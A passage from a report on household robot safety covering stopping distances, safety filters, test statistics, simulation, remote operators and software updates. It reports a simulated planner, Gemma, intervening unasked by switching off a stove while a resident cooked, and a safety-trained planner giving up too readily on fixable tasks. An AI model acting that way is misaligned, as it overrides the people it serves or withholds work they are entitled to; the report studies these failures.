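A household could also leave space at the top of the cup. The container was 8 centimetres wide, so a tilt of 22.3 degrees raised the water by 1.6 centimetres at the edge. Two centimetres of space would probably have prevented the spill even with the abrupt stop, and a lid would be better. A maker that permits only lidded cups can avoid much of this modelling, and an inspector can easily check the rule.

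### From noticing a person to standing still

A robot's stopping time starts when a person enters its path. Besides braking, it includes waiting for a sensor reading, recognising the person and carrying out any commands the robot has already committed to. The table shows a worked example for the water-carrying arm. The first two rows are assumptions, and the half second is the time π0.7 needs to carry out 25 commands at its usual rate.

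| Stage | Policy has to react | Separate function stops the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a sensor reading | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Recognising the person | 0.10 s | 0.02 s |
| Finishing committed commands | 0.50 s | 0 s |
| Braking without a spill | 0.87 s | 0.87 s |
| **Total** | **1.50 s** | **0.92 s** |
| Distance the arm travels | 52 cm | 24 cm |
| Distance a person walks | 2.4 m | 1.5 m |

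The distances assume steady braking from 0.49 metres a second and a person approaching at 1.6 metres a second, a walking speed engineers commonly use for such calculations. Even with the separate function, the person and the arm together cover 1.7 metres before the arm stops. Stopping abruptly would shorten that by about 26 centimetres but would spill the water.

Few kitchens are large enough for a robot and a person to stay 1.7 metres apart. A robot that stopped whenever someone came closer than that would rarely finish a task such as making tea, so it can't rely only on stopping in time. It also has to move slowly near people and limit the harm from any contact. Faster computing helps less than one might expect from the total, because braking takes up most of the remaining time.

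This is where protection viability, the requirement from Tsai and colleagues that a safe response must remain possible, becomes useful. Suppose NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second and someone appears 80 centimetres ahead. If it can slow down by 2 metres per second squared, it needs 49 centimetres plus whatever it covers before braking. Now give it a nearly full mug. If it holds the mug level, keeping the water's tilt within 5 degrees limits its deceleration to about

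g × tan 5° ≈ 0.86 metres per second squared

and it needs at least 1.14 metres. It can no longer avoid both the collision and the spill by braking, although its view of the room and its instruction haven't changed. The robot should have slowed down when it picked up the mug.

Tsai and colleagues propose using water and a padded moving obstacle to test whether a robot carrying a drink can stop safely. Testers would first vary the load, floor grip and clearance to find out when a safe stop is still possible. They would then let the robot choose when to act and compare its choice with that limit. If no harmless option remains, the robot should avoid the person first and then limit the spill. Leaving the drink on the nearest table would count as safe non-completion.

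Stopping may also leave a danger in place. If the arm stops while pulling on the lamp cord from Tsai and colleagues' earlier example, the cord stays taut and may still drag down the pitcher. A gripper that freezes around someone's finger keeps squeezing it, but one that always opens when it stops will drop whatever it holds.

### Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes commands that would lead to a dangerous state. Engineers define the safe set as

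C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

where x describes the robot and its surroundings, and h is a number that falls to zero at the edge of safety. The speed limit in the semantic monitor CORE is one case of a general rule, which allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and the constant α sets how cautious the filter is. In CORE, h is the distance to the forbidden area and α is 0.25 per second.

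Choosing h is the difficult part. Distance to a person is not enough for a heavy robot, because it may be moving too fast to stop. A better choice is

h(x) = d − v × t − v² / (2a)

where d is the distance, v the approach speed, t the reaction delay and a the deceleration the robot can achieve. This h is positive only while the robot still has room to stop before reaching a person who stands still. For someone who is walking towards it, the formula also has to subtract the distance they could cover.

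Another approach keeps a trusted backup controller ready, usually a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Before the robot carries out a command, the system predicts the next state, x′, and then predicts what would happen if the backup took over there. It accepts the command only if

h(b(t, x′)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T

where b(t, x′) is the state after the backup has run for t seconds, and the robot must be at stable rest by time T. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. The robot already verified this backup in the previous step, so in theory it always has a safe way out, however bad the policy's commands are.

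That is a much stronger claim than any developer can make for the policy alone, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. But it holds only if the system predicts the robot's movement correctly. If the filter is set for NEO to brake at 2 metres per second squared and a wet bathroom floor allows only 1, the braking distance from 1.4 metres a second doubles from 49 to 98 centimetres. The filter will let through commands that make a collision unavoidable.

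Other assumptions can also fail in homes. A camera may miss a cat behind a laundry basket. The backup may call for a step backwards into a space where a child has just sat down. The robot can measure a cup's weight without detecting whether it contains sugar or hot soup. Some fallbacks protect against one hazard but create another, such as a sudden stop that throws the soup.

Tsai and colleagues add a security condition. The parts of the robot that perform the task may fail, but they must not be able to bypass the filter. If an operator's command or a software update can reach the motors by another route, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies to the robot.

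Filters remain one of the best ways to constrain a generalist policy, particularly for collisions and joint limits, where h depends on quantities the robot can measure. Their guarantees are easiest to defend for a slow robot that carries a small set of loads. A maker should state the worst floor grip, longest delay and heaviest load it assumed, and test the robot at those values. The robot also needs limits on motor current and soft surfaces in case the filter's prediction is wrong.

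### Allegations and incidents

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, made the best-known allegation about a humanoid's force. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02, the model before Figure 03, produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. That outlet reports that the gash was three quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports a quarter of an inch. Gruendel also claims that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective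 investors.

Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court, according to Thubron. The case appears to have had no public ruling or settlement by early October 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

Neither report of the alleged impact tests gives the force in newtons, the robot's speed, the part that struck or the area of contact. Without those details, nobody outside the company can compare the tests with the contact limits above or judge what they imply for Figure 03. Protective functions may keep the force low in use, so a strong motor doesn't by itself prove that a robot is unsafe. The refrigerator allegation is more worrying because, if it is true, any limits the robot had did not prevent the damage.

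There seems to be no confirmed public report of a chore-performing humanoid injuring someone in a home. This is weak evidence of safety because so few paying households have one. Near misses are even less likely than injuries to become public. We know about NEO's near-fall at the dishwasher because it happened in front of a journalist.

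## Evaluation gaps: what test results can and cannot show

Few robots do chores in homes, so the evidence for their safety has to come mainly from tests. These tests currently have four gaps. Most contain too few trials to estimate a success rate precisely. They usually take place in settings unlike the customer's home. They count completed tasks, but a household also needs to know about harm. And the maker may have replaced the software before anyone outside the company reads the results.

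### Too few trials

A robot that loads a mug into a dishwasher 20 times out of 20 in testing could still fail about one time in six. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p<sup>20</sup>. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is 83.2%, which is therefore the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval.

Ten trials are even less informative. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands. Thirty-nine of the papers reported the number of real trials behind each success rate, most often ten. Another 19 reported real-robot tests without giving the number of trials. The survey cites a warning from researchers at the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

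For n trials with an observed success rate p, the Wilson interval, a standard approximation, has its two ends at

(2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Fifty successes in 100 trials give an interval from 40% to 60%. Abuelsamen accordingly recommends about 100 real trials for each success rate that a paper reports.

Comparing two policies takes more work, because both rates are uncertain. The number of trials needed for each policy is about

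n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the true success rates and m is their average. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. Testers can reduce the number by giving both policies the same starting arrangements. For a 20-point difference, Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough if the policies get different results in 30% of them.

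An evaluation can include many episodes but few trials of each condition. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran more than 800 episodes on real robots, but these covered seven models and many variations of each task, and each policy tried each variation only once. This is a sensible way to sample a wide range of conditions, but it can't show how reliably a policy handles any one of them.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

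Running more trials is less useful if they all take place in settings unlike the homes where the robot will work. *ZimaBlue* (2026), which is typical of current practice, reports ten trials per task on an arm in a laboratory. *MolmoAct2* (2026) had an outside company test a two-armed robot, which should have made the results more trustworthy. But the company made the test too easy by placing the objects in the same three arrangements it had used to collect the training data.

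In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues tested two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that had supplied no training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in the sink. The team ran ten trials for each combination of task and home, which makes 90 if they tested every task in every home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. They report that the robots succeeded consistently in each home, and they chart the scores but give no overall success rate.

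On its website, Physical Intelligence reports an 83% success rate for π0.5 at putting named objects of familiar kinds in the right place. Those tests took place in mock rooms, which Black and colleagues used for most of their comparisons. They found that scores in the mock rooms were representative of scores in three real homes, which is a small sample for that claim.

In the mock rooms, performance generally improved as the training data grew from 3 to 104 locations, until the policy did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves. Training in more locations may therefore remove much of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar room. However, some homes still had drawer handles the robot couldn't manage or cabinets it struggled to open. Its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

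Figure's later test covered 30 unfamiliar homes, but the company's 56% success rate can't show what happened in the other 44% of trials. *RDT2* (2026) describes a strict test in which the robot, surroundings, objects and instruction wording were all new to the policy. The test used two kinds of arm, more than 100 objects and 256 trials, but again only three environments.

Other results suggest that success usually falls when conditions change:

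- *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots. The one that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded in 80.2% of trials on familiar tasks and 25.2% on unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar scenes, the best average among all twelve was 15.5%.
- In *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark, the strongest policy fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the test conditions differed from the training data.
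- In *RoboCasa365* (2026), success in ten unfamiliar simulated kitchens rose from 29.6% to 39.6% when the developers increased the training kitchens from 5 to 25. Increasing them to 2,500 raised it only to 44.7%.

Small details can affect test results. *MolmoB0T* (2026) tested a door-opening policy in three real settings and found that it gripped less reliably on two doors with handles on the right. Such doors were rare in its training data. A maker that tested only doors with handles on the left would have missed this weakness.

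The most informative test in new homes so far was simulated. *HomeLoop* (2026) simulates homes in which a planner directs a robot and connected household devices. It tested Gemma, an open model from Google, in ten additional homes, using only tasks that a scripted program had already shown to be possible. Gemma passed 42.0% of the 174 combinations of home and task, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results on the same tasks in the main test house.

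Gemma also intervened in 15 runs when it should not have, compared with none in the main house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where *HomeLoop* tested this. An inspector who saw only the main house's results would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

### Success scores that leave out harm

The success rate is a poor substitute for a count of harmful events. *RDT2* counts a wiping trial as successful if the robot picks up the towel and makes a clear wiping movement on the target surface. The robot could do both and still knock a glass off the table. Similarly, in *π0.5*, a plate that never reaches the sink lowers the score by about the same amount whether the robot left it on the counter or smashed it. That robot also had no separate collision detection, so testers would have had to notice any contact themselves.

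A success score can hide mistakes made during a task. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with 120 tasks to test policies trained on real-world data. In one run, the robot first dropped a milk jug outside the bin and put an orange in the bin, though nobody had asked for it. The run still received full marks because the right objects ended up in the right place. With a glass jug in a real kitchen, the same run would have left broken glass on the floor.

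RoboLab records events such as grasping the wrong object and unintended collisions. Robot makers could record the same events in their own trials with little extra effort. Other tests cover abstention and hazard recognition, though most use images or simulation.

A policy's success rate alone does not show how safe it is. A policy that gives up early may have a low success rate but never hurt anyone. A maker should therefore report each trial as completed, safely abandoned or harmful, and record near misses separately. A trial in which the robot finishes the task but scalds someone should be reported as harmful.

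### How many runs rare harm requires

Let p now be the chance that a single task run causes harm. The chance of n runs without a harmful event is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For small p, this falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without harm, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful event in 10,000 task runs, a maker needs about 30,000 runs without one. If a single harmful event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000. At five minutes a run, 30,000 runs would keep one robot busy day and night for 104 days.

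At a rate of one harmful event per 10,000 tasks, 10,000 robots that each do 20 tasks a day would cause about 20 harmful events a day, or 7,300 a year. The same rate looks reassuring to a single household, which would see a harmful event about once every 500 days.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how severe the failures are. Twenty failures a day across 10,000 homes would be a minor nuisance if each chipped a plate, but a catastrophe if each scalded a child. If the maker aimed for less than one serious injury a year across all 10,000 robots, it would need about 219 million test runs without a serious injury.

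Even these numbers are too optimistic because they hold only if the runs are independent. Runs in one home share the same hob, floor, lighting and people. If the kettle always stands at the back of the counter, a thousand runs there provide almost no evidence about a home where it stands at the edge. The runs also use the same robot and policy, either of which may have a fault that shows up only in certain rooms.

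Statisticians often estimate how much this matters with

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where n<sub>eff</sub> is the equivalent number of independent runs, k the number of runs per home and ρ the correlation between runs in the same home. Suppose a maker does 1,000 runs in each of 30 homes. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, those 30,000 runs are worth about 2,700 independent ones.

Some hazards may be present in only a few homes. Suppose one home in 50 has hob knobs at a height where the robot tends to bump them and turn them on. The chance that 30 randomly chosen homes include no such home is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 55%, and more runs in the same 30 homes would not reveal the hazard. With only three test homes, as in *π0.5*, a problem that never appears in testing could still occur in up to 63% of all homes, at 95% confidence.

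Abuelsamen makes the same point about objects. A developer needs about 93 new objects to estimate success on new objects to within ten points, and repeated trials with one object are no substitute. Forty of the surveyed papers state how many new objects they used, and half of those tested ten or fewer. Makers should report the number of homes as prominently as the number of trials, and describe how they chose the homes. A convenient sample, such as volunteers with tidy flats and no pets, would give misleading results.

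### Results from older software

A test result applies only to the software the robot was running at the time. By April 2026, about a year after *π0.5*, Ai and colleagues were presenting π0.7. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reports clear gains in speed and reliability with each model from π0 through π0.5 to π0.6. Neither failures nor a clean safety record from the oldest model would therefore be a sound basis for judging the newest.

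A better average may also hide a decline in one chore. Suppose an update reduces success at unloading knives from 70% to 60%. By the earlier calculation, the maker would need about 356 trials of that chore with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. To test for rare harm, the maker would have to repeat the 30,000 runs unless it could show that the update doesn't affect the relevant behaviour.

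Test results can change even when the model doesn't. A researcher at Physical Intelligence describes an early air fryer experiment in which success rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. This suggests that the robot can do the task when it is explained well, but the 95% may not apply if the team refined the wording for the test and the customer uses ordinary speech.

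Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a newly trained version of a model needs validation before release. Each test result should therefore identify the model version, prompt, settings and robot hardware.

### Stopping a test at the right time

Testers can save trials by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, but this is a mistake with an ordinary statistical test. Chance differences come and go as trials accumulate, so a tester who checks after every trial and stops at the first significant difference will report false improvements too often.

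Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, run an old and a new policy in pairs and give each run a score from 0 to 1. A running total of evidence, X, begins at 1. After each pair, they update it:

X<sub>after</sub> = X<sub>before</sub> × (1 + ξ(r<sub>new</sub> − r<sub>old</sub>))

where r<sub>new</sub> and r<sub>old</sub> are the scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the pair gets. The method chooses ξ before it sees the result. When X reaches 20, the test stops and the new policy counts as better. If the new policy is in fact no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

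Suppose the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every pair, and ξ is 0.5. Each pair multiplies X by 1.2, so the test stops after 17 pairs. If the scores are nearly equal, the test may reach its limit without a decision.

Snyder's group developed a sequential test called STEP in 2025. It works very well but accepts only success or failure. The 2026 method accepts partial credit, so it can detect differences between policies in fewer trials. Snyder and colleagues applied both methods to existing results from five tasks on real robots, with 50 trials per task for each of two policies. STEP would have needed 376 of the 500 trials, and the new method 286. In an apple-cutting task, 50 trials of each policy weren't enough to distinguish them by success or failure alone, but 29 were enough with partial credit. An older general method needed slightly fewer trials across the five tasks, 260,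 so most of the reduction came from using partial credit.

These tests are a clear improvement for choosing between two policies, but they don't show that the better one is safe. Snyder and colleagues also warn that the tests' guarantees depend on the trials being independent. The tests can't shorten the 30,000 runs much, because runs without harm add evidence slowly however often someone checks the results. They help more when a robot is dangerous. If it causes harm in one run in 100, a tester who monitors the results will probably find out within a few hundred runs and can stop early.

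### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials are cheap and hurt nobody, so a maker can run thousands of them in many different kitchens, but it is hard to know how far to trust the results. X2Real found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores after careful calibration of the robots' appearance and movement. But Abuelsamen cites a case in which one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task.

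Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator. For each real trial, they recreate the same object and starting position in simulation. They then run many more simulated trials and calculate

estimate = average(Y − S) over the n paired trials + average(S) over all n + N simulated trials

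where Y is the real score, S the simulated score, n the number of paired trials and N the number of extra simulated ones. The first part measures how far the simulator is off.

Suppose the real robot averages 55% in 60 paired trials and the simulator averages 70%, so the correction is −15 points. If the simulator averages 68% over all its trials, the estimate for the real robot is 53%. The method also calculates a confidence interval that remains valid even if the simulator is poor.

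A poor simulator saves no real trials, however. The method helps only if

Var(Y − S) < Var(Y)

For a simulator to be useful, the gap between real and simulated scores must vary less than the real scores do. If both sets of scores have the same spread, their correlation must exceed 0.5. A simulator whose scores are always 15 points too high is easy to correct, but one that is wrong in a different way each time is useless.

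Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Their method saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between paired scores was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none in a third test where it was about −0.05. These savings are useful but modest, given that the method used hundreds of simulated trials.

The number of real trials still limits how precisely rare harm can be estimated. If neither the robot nor the simulator shows any harm in 60 paired trials, the simulator could still miss harm in up to about 5% of real runs, by the same 3/n rule. A million more simulated runs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. Many household injuries also involve things that are hard to simulate, such as sloshing liquids, cloth and skin.

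Some developers are trying to replace hand-built simulators with learned ones. A learned world simulator is a video model that takes an image and a robot's commands and generates what the cameras would see next. A tester could start it from a photograph of a customer's kitchen instead of spending days building a copy. Badithela and colleagues consider this promising but warn that such models still generate events that would not happen and reproduce real motion imperfectly. They may be least accurate at simulating accidents, which matter most in safety testing. If the training videos contain few accidents, the model may show a glass staying upright when a real one would have fallen.

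Simulation is still useful for finding problems. The stove incidents in *HomeLoop* gave its developers something specific to fix, whether or not the rate would be the same in real homes. A benchmark also needs test scenes that developers can't train on. X2Real keeps its training and test conditions separate because a developer could otherwise raise the score by memorising scenes.

### Blind comparisons and red teaming

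Testers can influence results without meaning to, for instance by placing a cup where they know their own robot can reach it. Blind testing prevents this. In RoboArena, a shared evaluation, testers at seven institutions use the standard DROID arm and cameras to compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. This makes it harder for one laboratory's habits or one company's interests to decide the result.

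Abuelsamen criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy, despite thousands of runs. But the data can support firmer conclusions. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the results for four of the policies and could rank all four after 1,419 trials. With the older method they used for comparison, they still couldn't separate two of the policies after 1,881 trials.

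A ranking has limited value for household safety because the best of four policies may still be too dangerous to use. RoboArena also can't show how a policy would behave on a walking robot with different hands. Its most useful feature is its organisation, because several independent groups could run the same blind tests on household robots and count harmful events if makers agreed to supply the robots.

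Red teaming means looking for conditions in which a system fails. On a real robot this is slow and can break things. Predictive red teaming estimates how well a policy would do in a changed environment without running it there. Badithela and colleagues report that its predictions have ranked environmental changes in much the same order as real trials. A maker could use it to decide whether its next 50 real trials should test dim light or an unfamiliar worktop.

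Red teaming finds weaknesses but can't produce an overall failure rate, because testers deliberately choose difficult conditions. Current predictions are also about whether the robot will complete its task, so people still have to identify the hazards and consider which failures would hurt someone.

### Can tests before sale show that harm is rare?

A serious objection to demanding such evidence is that nobody can do enough realistic runs to show that severe injuries are extremely rare. By the time a maker had finished even 30,000 runs, it would probably have new software. A regulator that insisted on direct proof would therefore keep every household robot off the market, including ones that might prevent injuries by picking toys up off the stairs.

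The arithmetic behind this objection is correct. But a maker doesn't have to wait for dangerous situations to arise by chance. It can stage them. For one type of hazard,

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm in that situation)

Suppose someone reaches into the robot's path in one task out of 1,000. To keep harm from this cause below one in 10,000 tasks, the robot must cause harm in fewer than one in ten of these encounters. Thirty staged encounters without harm, using a padded dummy arm and force sensors, are enough to support this claim at 95% confidence. In ordinary use, it would take about 30,000 tasks to observe that many encounters.

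The advantage shrinks as the number of hazard types grows. With 20 equally common types, the robot meets one of them in 2% of its tasks, and the maker needs 600 staged trials, spread evenly across the types, to support the same overall limit. A small team can run those trials in a few weeks, which is reasonable to require.

This calculation has two weak points. It requires the maker to know how often each situation occurs, which may vary greatly between a retired couple and a family with toddlers. It also covers only the hazards the maker has thought of. A staged test with a dummy arm gives no information about the risk from a lamp cord wound around a pitcher.

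Near misses can help find what the list omits. If 30 near misses occur in 3,000 runs, the rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, which is precise enough to show whether a change to the robot has helped. The same 3,000 runs without an injury would show only that injuries occur in fewer than one run in 1,000. Near misses are useful here only if they have the same causes as injuries. A glass set down too close to the edge can clearly lead to a broken glass, but a slightly jerky movement in an empty room may not lead to any harm.

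Testers should also record how close each run came to causing harm. If the contact limit is 140 newtons, a robot that presses with 20 newtons and one that presses with 135 both pass, but the second has almost no margin. Severity-graded scores use this information and could range from 0 for no unwanted contact, through a spill or a bruise, to 1 for an injury that needs hospital treatment. The method of Snyder and colleagues accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a maker could use it to test whether an update made the robot less dangerous.

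In a single average, however, a hundred small spills could outweigh or conceal one severe burn, so the maker should also publish the number of events in each severity class.

Tests based on staged hazards, near misses and graded scores can expose a dangerous robot before it reaches a home, and can support a narrow claim about a few tasks with well-understood hazards. They can't prove that a robot will almost never injure anyone, but that is a weak excuse for a maker to skip them, since a few hundred staged trials cost far less than developing the robot. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to limit what the robot may do at first and to keep collecting evidence after release.

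## Remote operators, software updates and security

A household robot's behaviour can change after the sale without anyone in the home touching it. One of the maker's employees may control it remotely, or the maker may update its software. Both require a network connection that an intruder could also use.

### A session in Expert Mode

1X calls its remote operation service Expert Mode. NEO "works autonomously by default", according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, and the owner books an expert for chores it doesn't know. SMARTmania reports that the expert is a 1X employee in the United States, who can connect only after the owner has scheduled a time and let them in by voice or through the phone app. The rings at the robot's ears are a different colour while the expert is connected. The expert wears a virtual reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye level,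 and steers the robot's movements.

Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners can also set up a list of harder tasks for the operators. In the same article, Børnich says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. The robot should enforce that limit during remote sessions too, since an operator watching through a camera can't feel that a pan is hot.

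1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can bar the robot from rooms such as the bedroom or bathroom. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table. The robot also can't clean a room it is barred from.

Each session also helps to train the model that runs on every NEO. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises that it won't sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. If an owner opts out, an operator can still see inside the home during a session, and NEO still sometimes sends sensor readings to 1X's servers while working alone. According to SMARTmania, the servers are not supposed to store these readings.

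Opting out is hard once data has been used for training. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that training on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". A litigator notes on Mondaq that guests appear in the robot's pictures without having agreed to anything.

It isn't clear how freely early buyers can refuse operator access or the use of their data for training. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that they must agree to let employees see inside their homes, and Børnich describes a social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data. Buyers might be able to accept operators but refuse training, but the documents 1X published at launch don't settle this. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers data from its website, orders and correspondence, but doesn't mention recordings from the robot's cameras. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that product descriptions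 are not a warranty and leave the details to terms of sale that customers see only when they buy. Buyers should check that those terms include the blurring, the barred rooms and the opt-out before they pay.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the performance data that its four-legged Spot robots send to the company excludes images, audio and detailed 3D scans by default. The user has to take a deliberate step to send those. Spot is not a household product, but a maker of household robots could adopt the same default and would collect less training data as a result.

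### When the connection drops

An operator's commands reach NEO over the home's wifi or a mobile network, and either can fail in the middle of a movement. A common safeguard is a timer on the robot that restarts whenever a message arrives. If the timer runs out, the robot takes back control.

If the limit is 200 milliseconds and the robot keeps moving at the last commanded speed until then, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels another 10 centimetres. At 8 metres a second, the top hand speed 1X lists for NEO, it could travel 1.6 metres, unless the arm reached full stretch first. Makers should therefore cap hand speed during remote sessions.

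If the connection drops, the robot needs something safe to do. Giving the chore back to the policy is a poor choice, since the owner probably booked an operator because the policy couldn't do it. A robot holding a casserole dish should put it down if it can and otherwise hold it steady. When the connection returns, delayed commands may arrive all at once. The robot should discard them, and the operator should look around again before continuing, in case a child has walked in.

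Losing the network connection can also disrupt autonomous work if part of the model runs in a data centre. NEO has a powerful Nvidia computer on board, but it also sends sensor data to 1X, which suggests that some tasks depend on the company's servers too. Ando wants developers to test robots without a network connection and report how long the robots can keep working. For a household robot, the most useful test would be to cut the connection at a bad moment, such as when the robot is mid-step carrying a full mug.

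### How remote help hides failures

In October 2024, Tesla showed its Optimus robots pouring drinks and chatting with guests. According to SMARTmania, people were remotely controlling some of what the robots did, and Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. 1X is open about its operators, but remote help can still make a policy look much better than it is.

Let p be the share of chores that the policy completes alone, and h the share of the remaining chores that an operator rescues. The household sees a success rate of

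S = p + (1 − p) × h

Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, and Market Business News notes that a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. If operators rescued 95% of the failures of a robot with that success rate, the household would see a success rate of 97.8%. If a bad update then cut the policy's own rate to 40%, the operators would be much busier, but the household would hardly notice because the rate it saw would fall only to 97%.

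The choice of chores can also hide failures. Suppose a family has 100 chores and books remote operators for the 40 hardest. The policy completes 57 of the other 60, a 95% success rate, but it can reliably do at most 57% of the family's chores.

Reporting remote help as a share of working time can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many jobs needed help. Sunday's robots worked without remote operation for 99.8% of the time over 121 folding jobs. If each job took an hour, the remaining 0.2% comes to about 14.5 minutes, enough for 29 interventions of 30 seconds each by an operator. Those could affect almost a quarter of the jobs, though Sunday may have needed far fewer.

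Ando recommends reporting how often the robot succeeds without intervention, how often people intervene and how long they operate it remotely. He also counts help that is easy to overlook, such as an engineer restarting the robot or an operator rewording a request that it misunderstood. These reports would be more useful if they separated booked sessions from rescues and recorded the reason for each rescue. An operator may take over to correct a failed task, such as a badly folded shirt, or to prevent harm, such as when a glass is about to fall, and the maker should log the second kind of rescue as a near miss.

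Public figures for NEO fall well short of this. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous. The article on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60–70%, but gives no source and doesn't explain whether that is a share of tasks or of time. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle a task of more than 30 seconds on its own.

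### What an update can take away

A faulty software update can affect every home that installs it, unlike a worn gripper, which affects only one. Updates are also part of what the customer is buying. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that NEO will grow in abilities "with every software update".

A policy can lose old skills as it gains new ones because all of its skills share the same parameters. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually counter it by mixing old training data with the new, so that training aims to

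minimise L<sub>new</sub>(θ) + λ × L<sub>old</sub>(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, each L measures how badly the policy reproduces one set of recordings, and λ sets the weight of the old ones. If λ is zero, nothing in training preserves the old skills. Even with a large λ, the total can improve while the policy gets worse at one rare chore.

Retraining can make a policy less cautious, which is harder to notice than a loss of skill. Suppose operators moved mugs slowly past people in the old recordings, but worked fast in empty rooms in the new ones. The retrained policy may carry mugs faster everywhere, which would probably raise both its success rate and the risk of scalding someone.

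Training a planner to make safer decisions can improve it overall but worsen some of its choices. The small planner that Cui and colleagues trained this way became much too quick to give up on mistakes it could have fixed. A change of wording can also do damage, even without retraining. In kitchen tests by Jang, Choi and colleagues, one added sentence made SmolVLA fail almost every genuine instruction. Both results come from generated images or simulation, so they can't show how often updates cause such problems in robots that people have bought.

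Ando warns that changing a prompt, a list of object labels or a set of tools can also alter a robot's timing, its false stops and what it classifies as safe. 1X lists continuous AI-based adaptation under calibration for its NEO robot, so two NEOs running the same software version may behave differently if they have adapted differently.

### Testing, releasing and undoing an update

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers run on both the old and the new version. For a household robot it should include ordinary chores, staged hazards and every accident or near miss that the maker has already tried to fix. A good average shouldn't compensate for a failure on the hazards. Ando proposes a gated score that captures this. In simplified form,

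score = Σ w<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub> if s<sub>g</sub> ≥ θ<sub>g</sub> for every critical item g, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the strength of the evidence on each item, w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of an ordinary item j, and θ<sub>g</sub> is the minimum for a critical item g, such as safety or security. An update that makes the robot better at folding towels but also makes it knock hob knobs would score zero.

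A regression suite can miss problems that appear only in real homes, so a maker should release an update to a small group of robots first. In the earlier example, 10,000 robots each do 20 tasks a day and cause one harmful event per 10,000 tasks, or 20 events a day. If an update raised the rate to one in 2,000 and every robot installed it at once, there would be 100 harmful events a day.

Suppose instead that only 100 robots run the update for ten days. Over their 20,000 tasks, the maker expects two harmful events if the update is sound and ten if it is faulty. If the maker halts the release at six or more, it has about a 93% chance of catching a faulty update and less than a 2% chance of stopping a sound one. A faulty update would cause about ten harmful events in the trial, compared with 1,000 in a full release over the same ten days.

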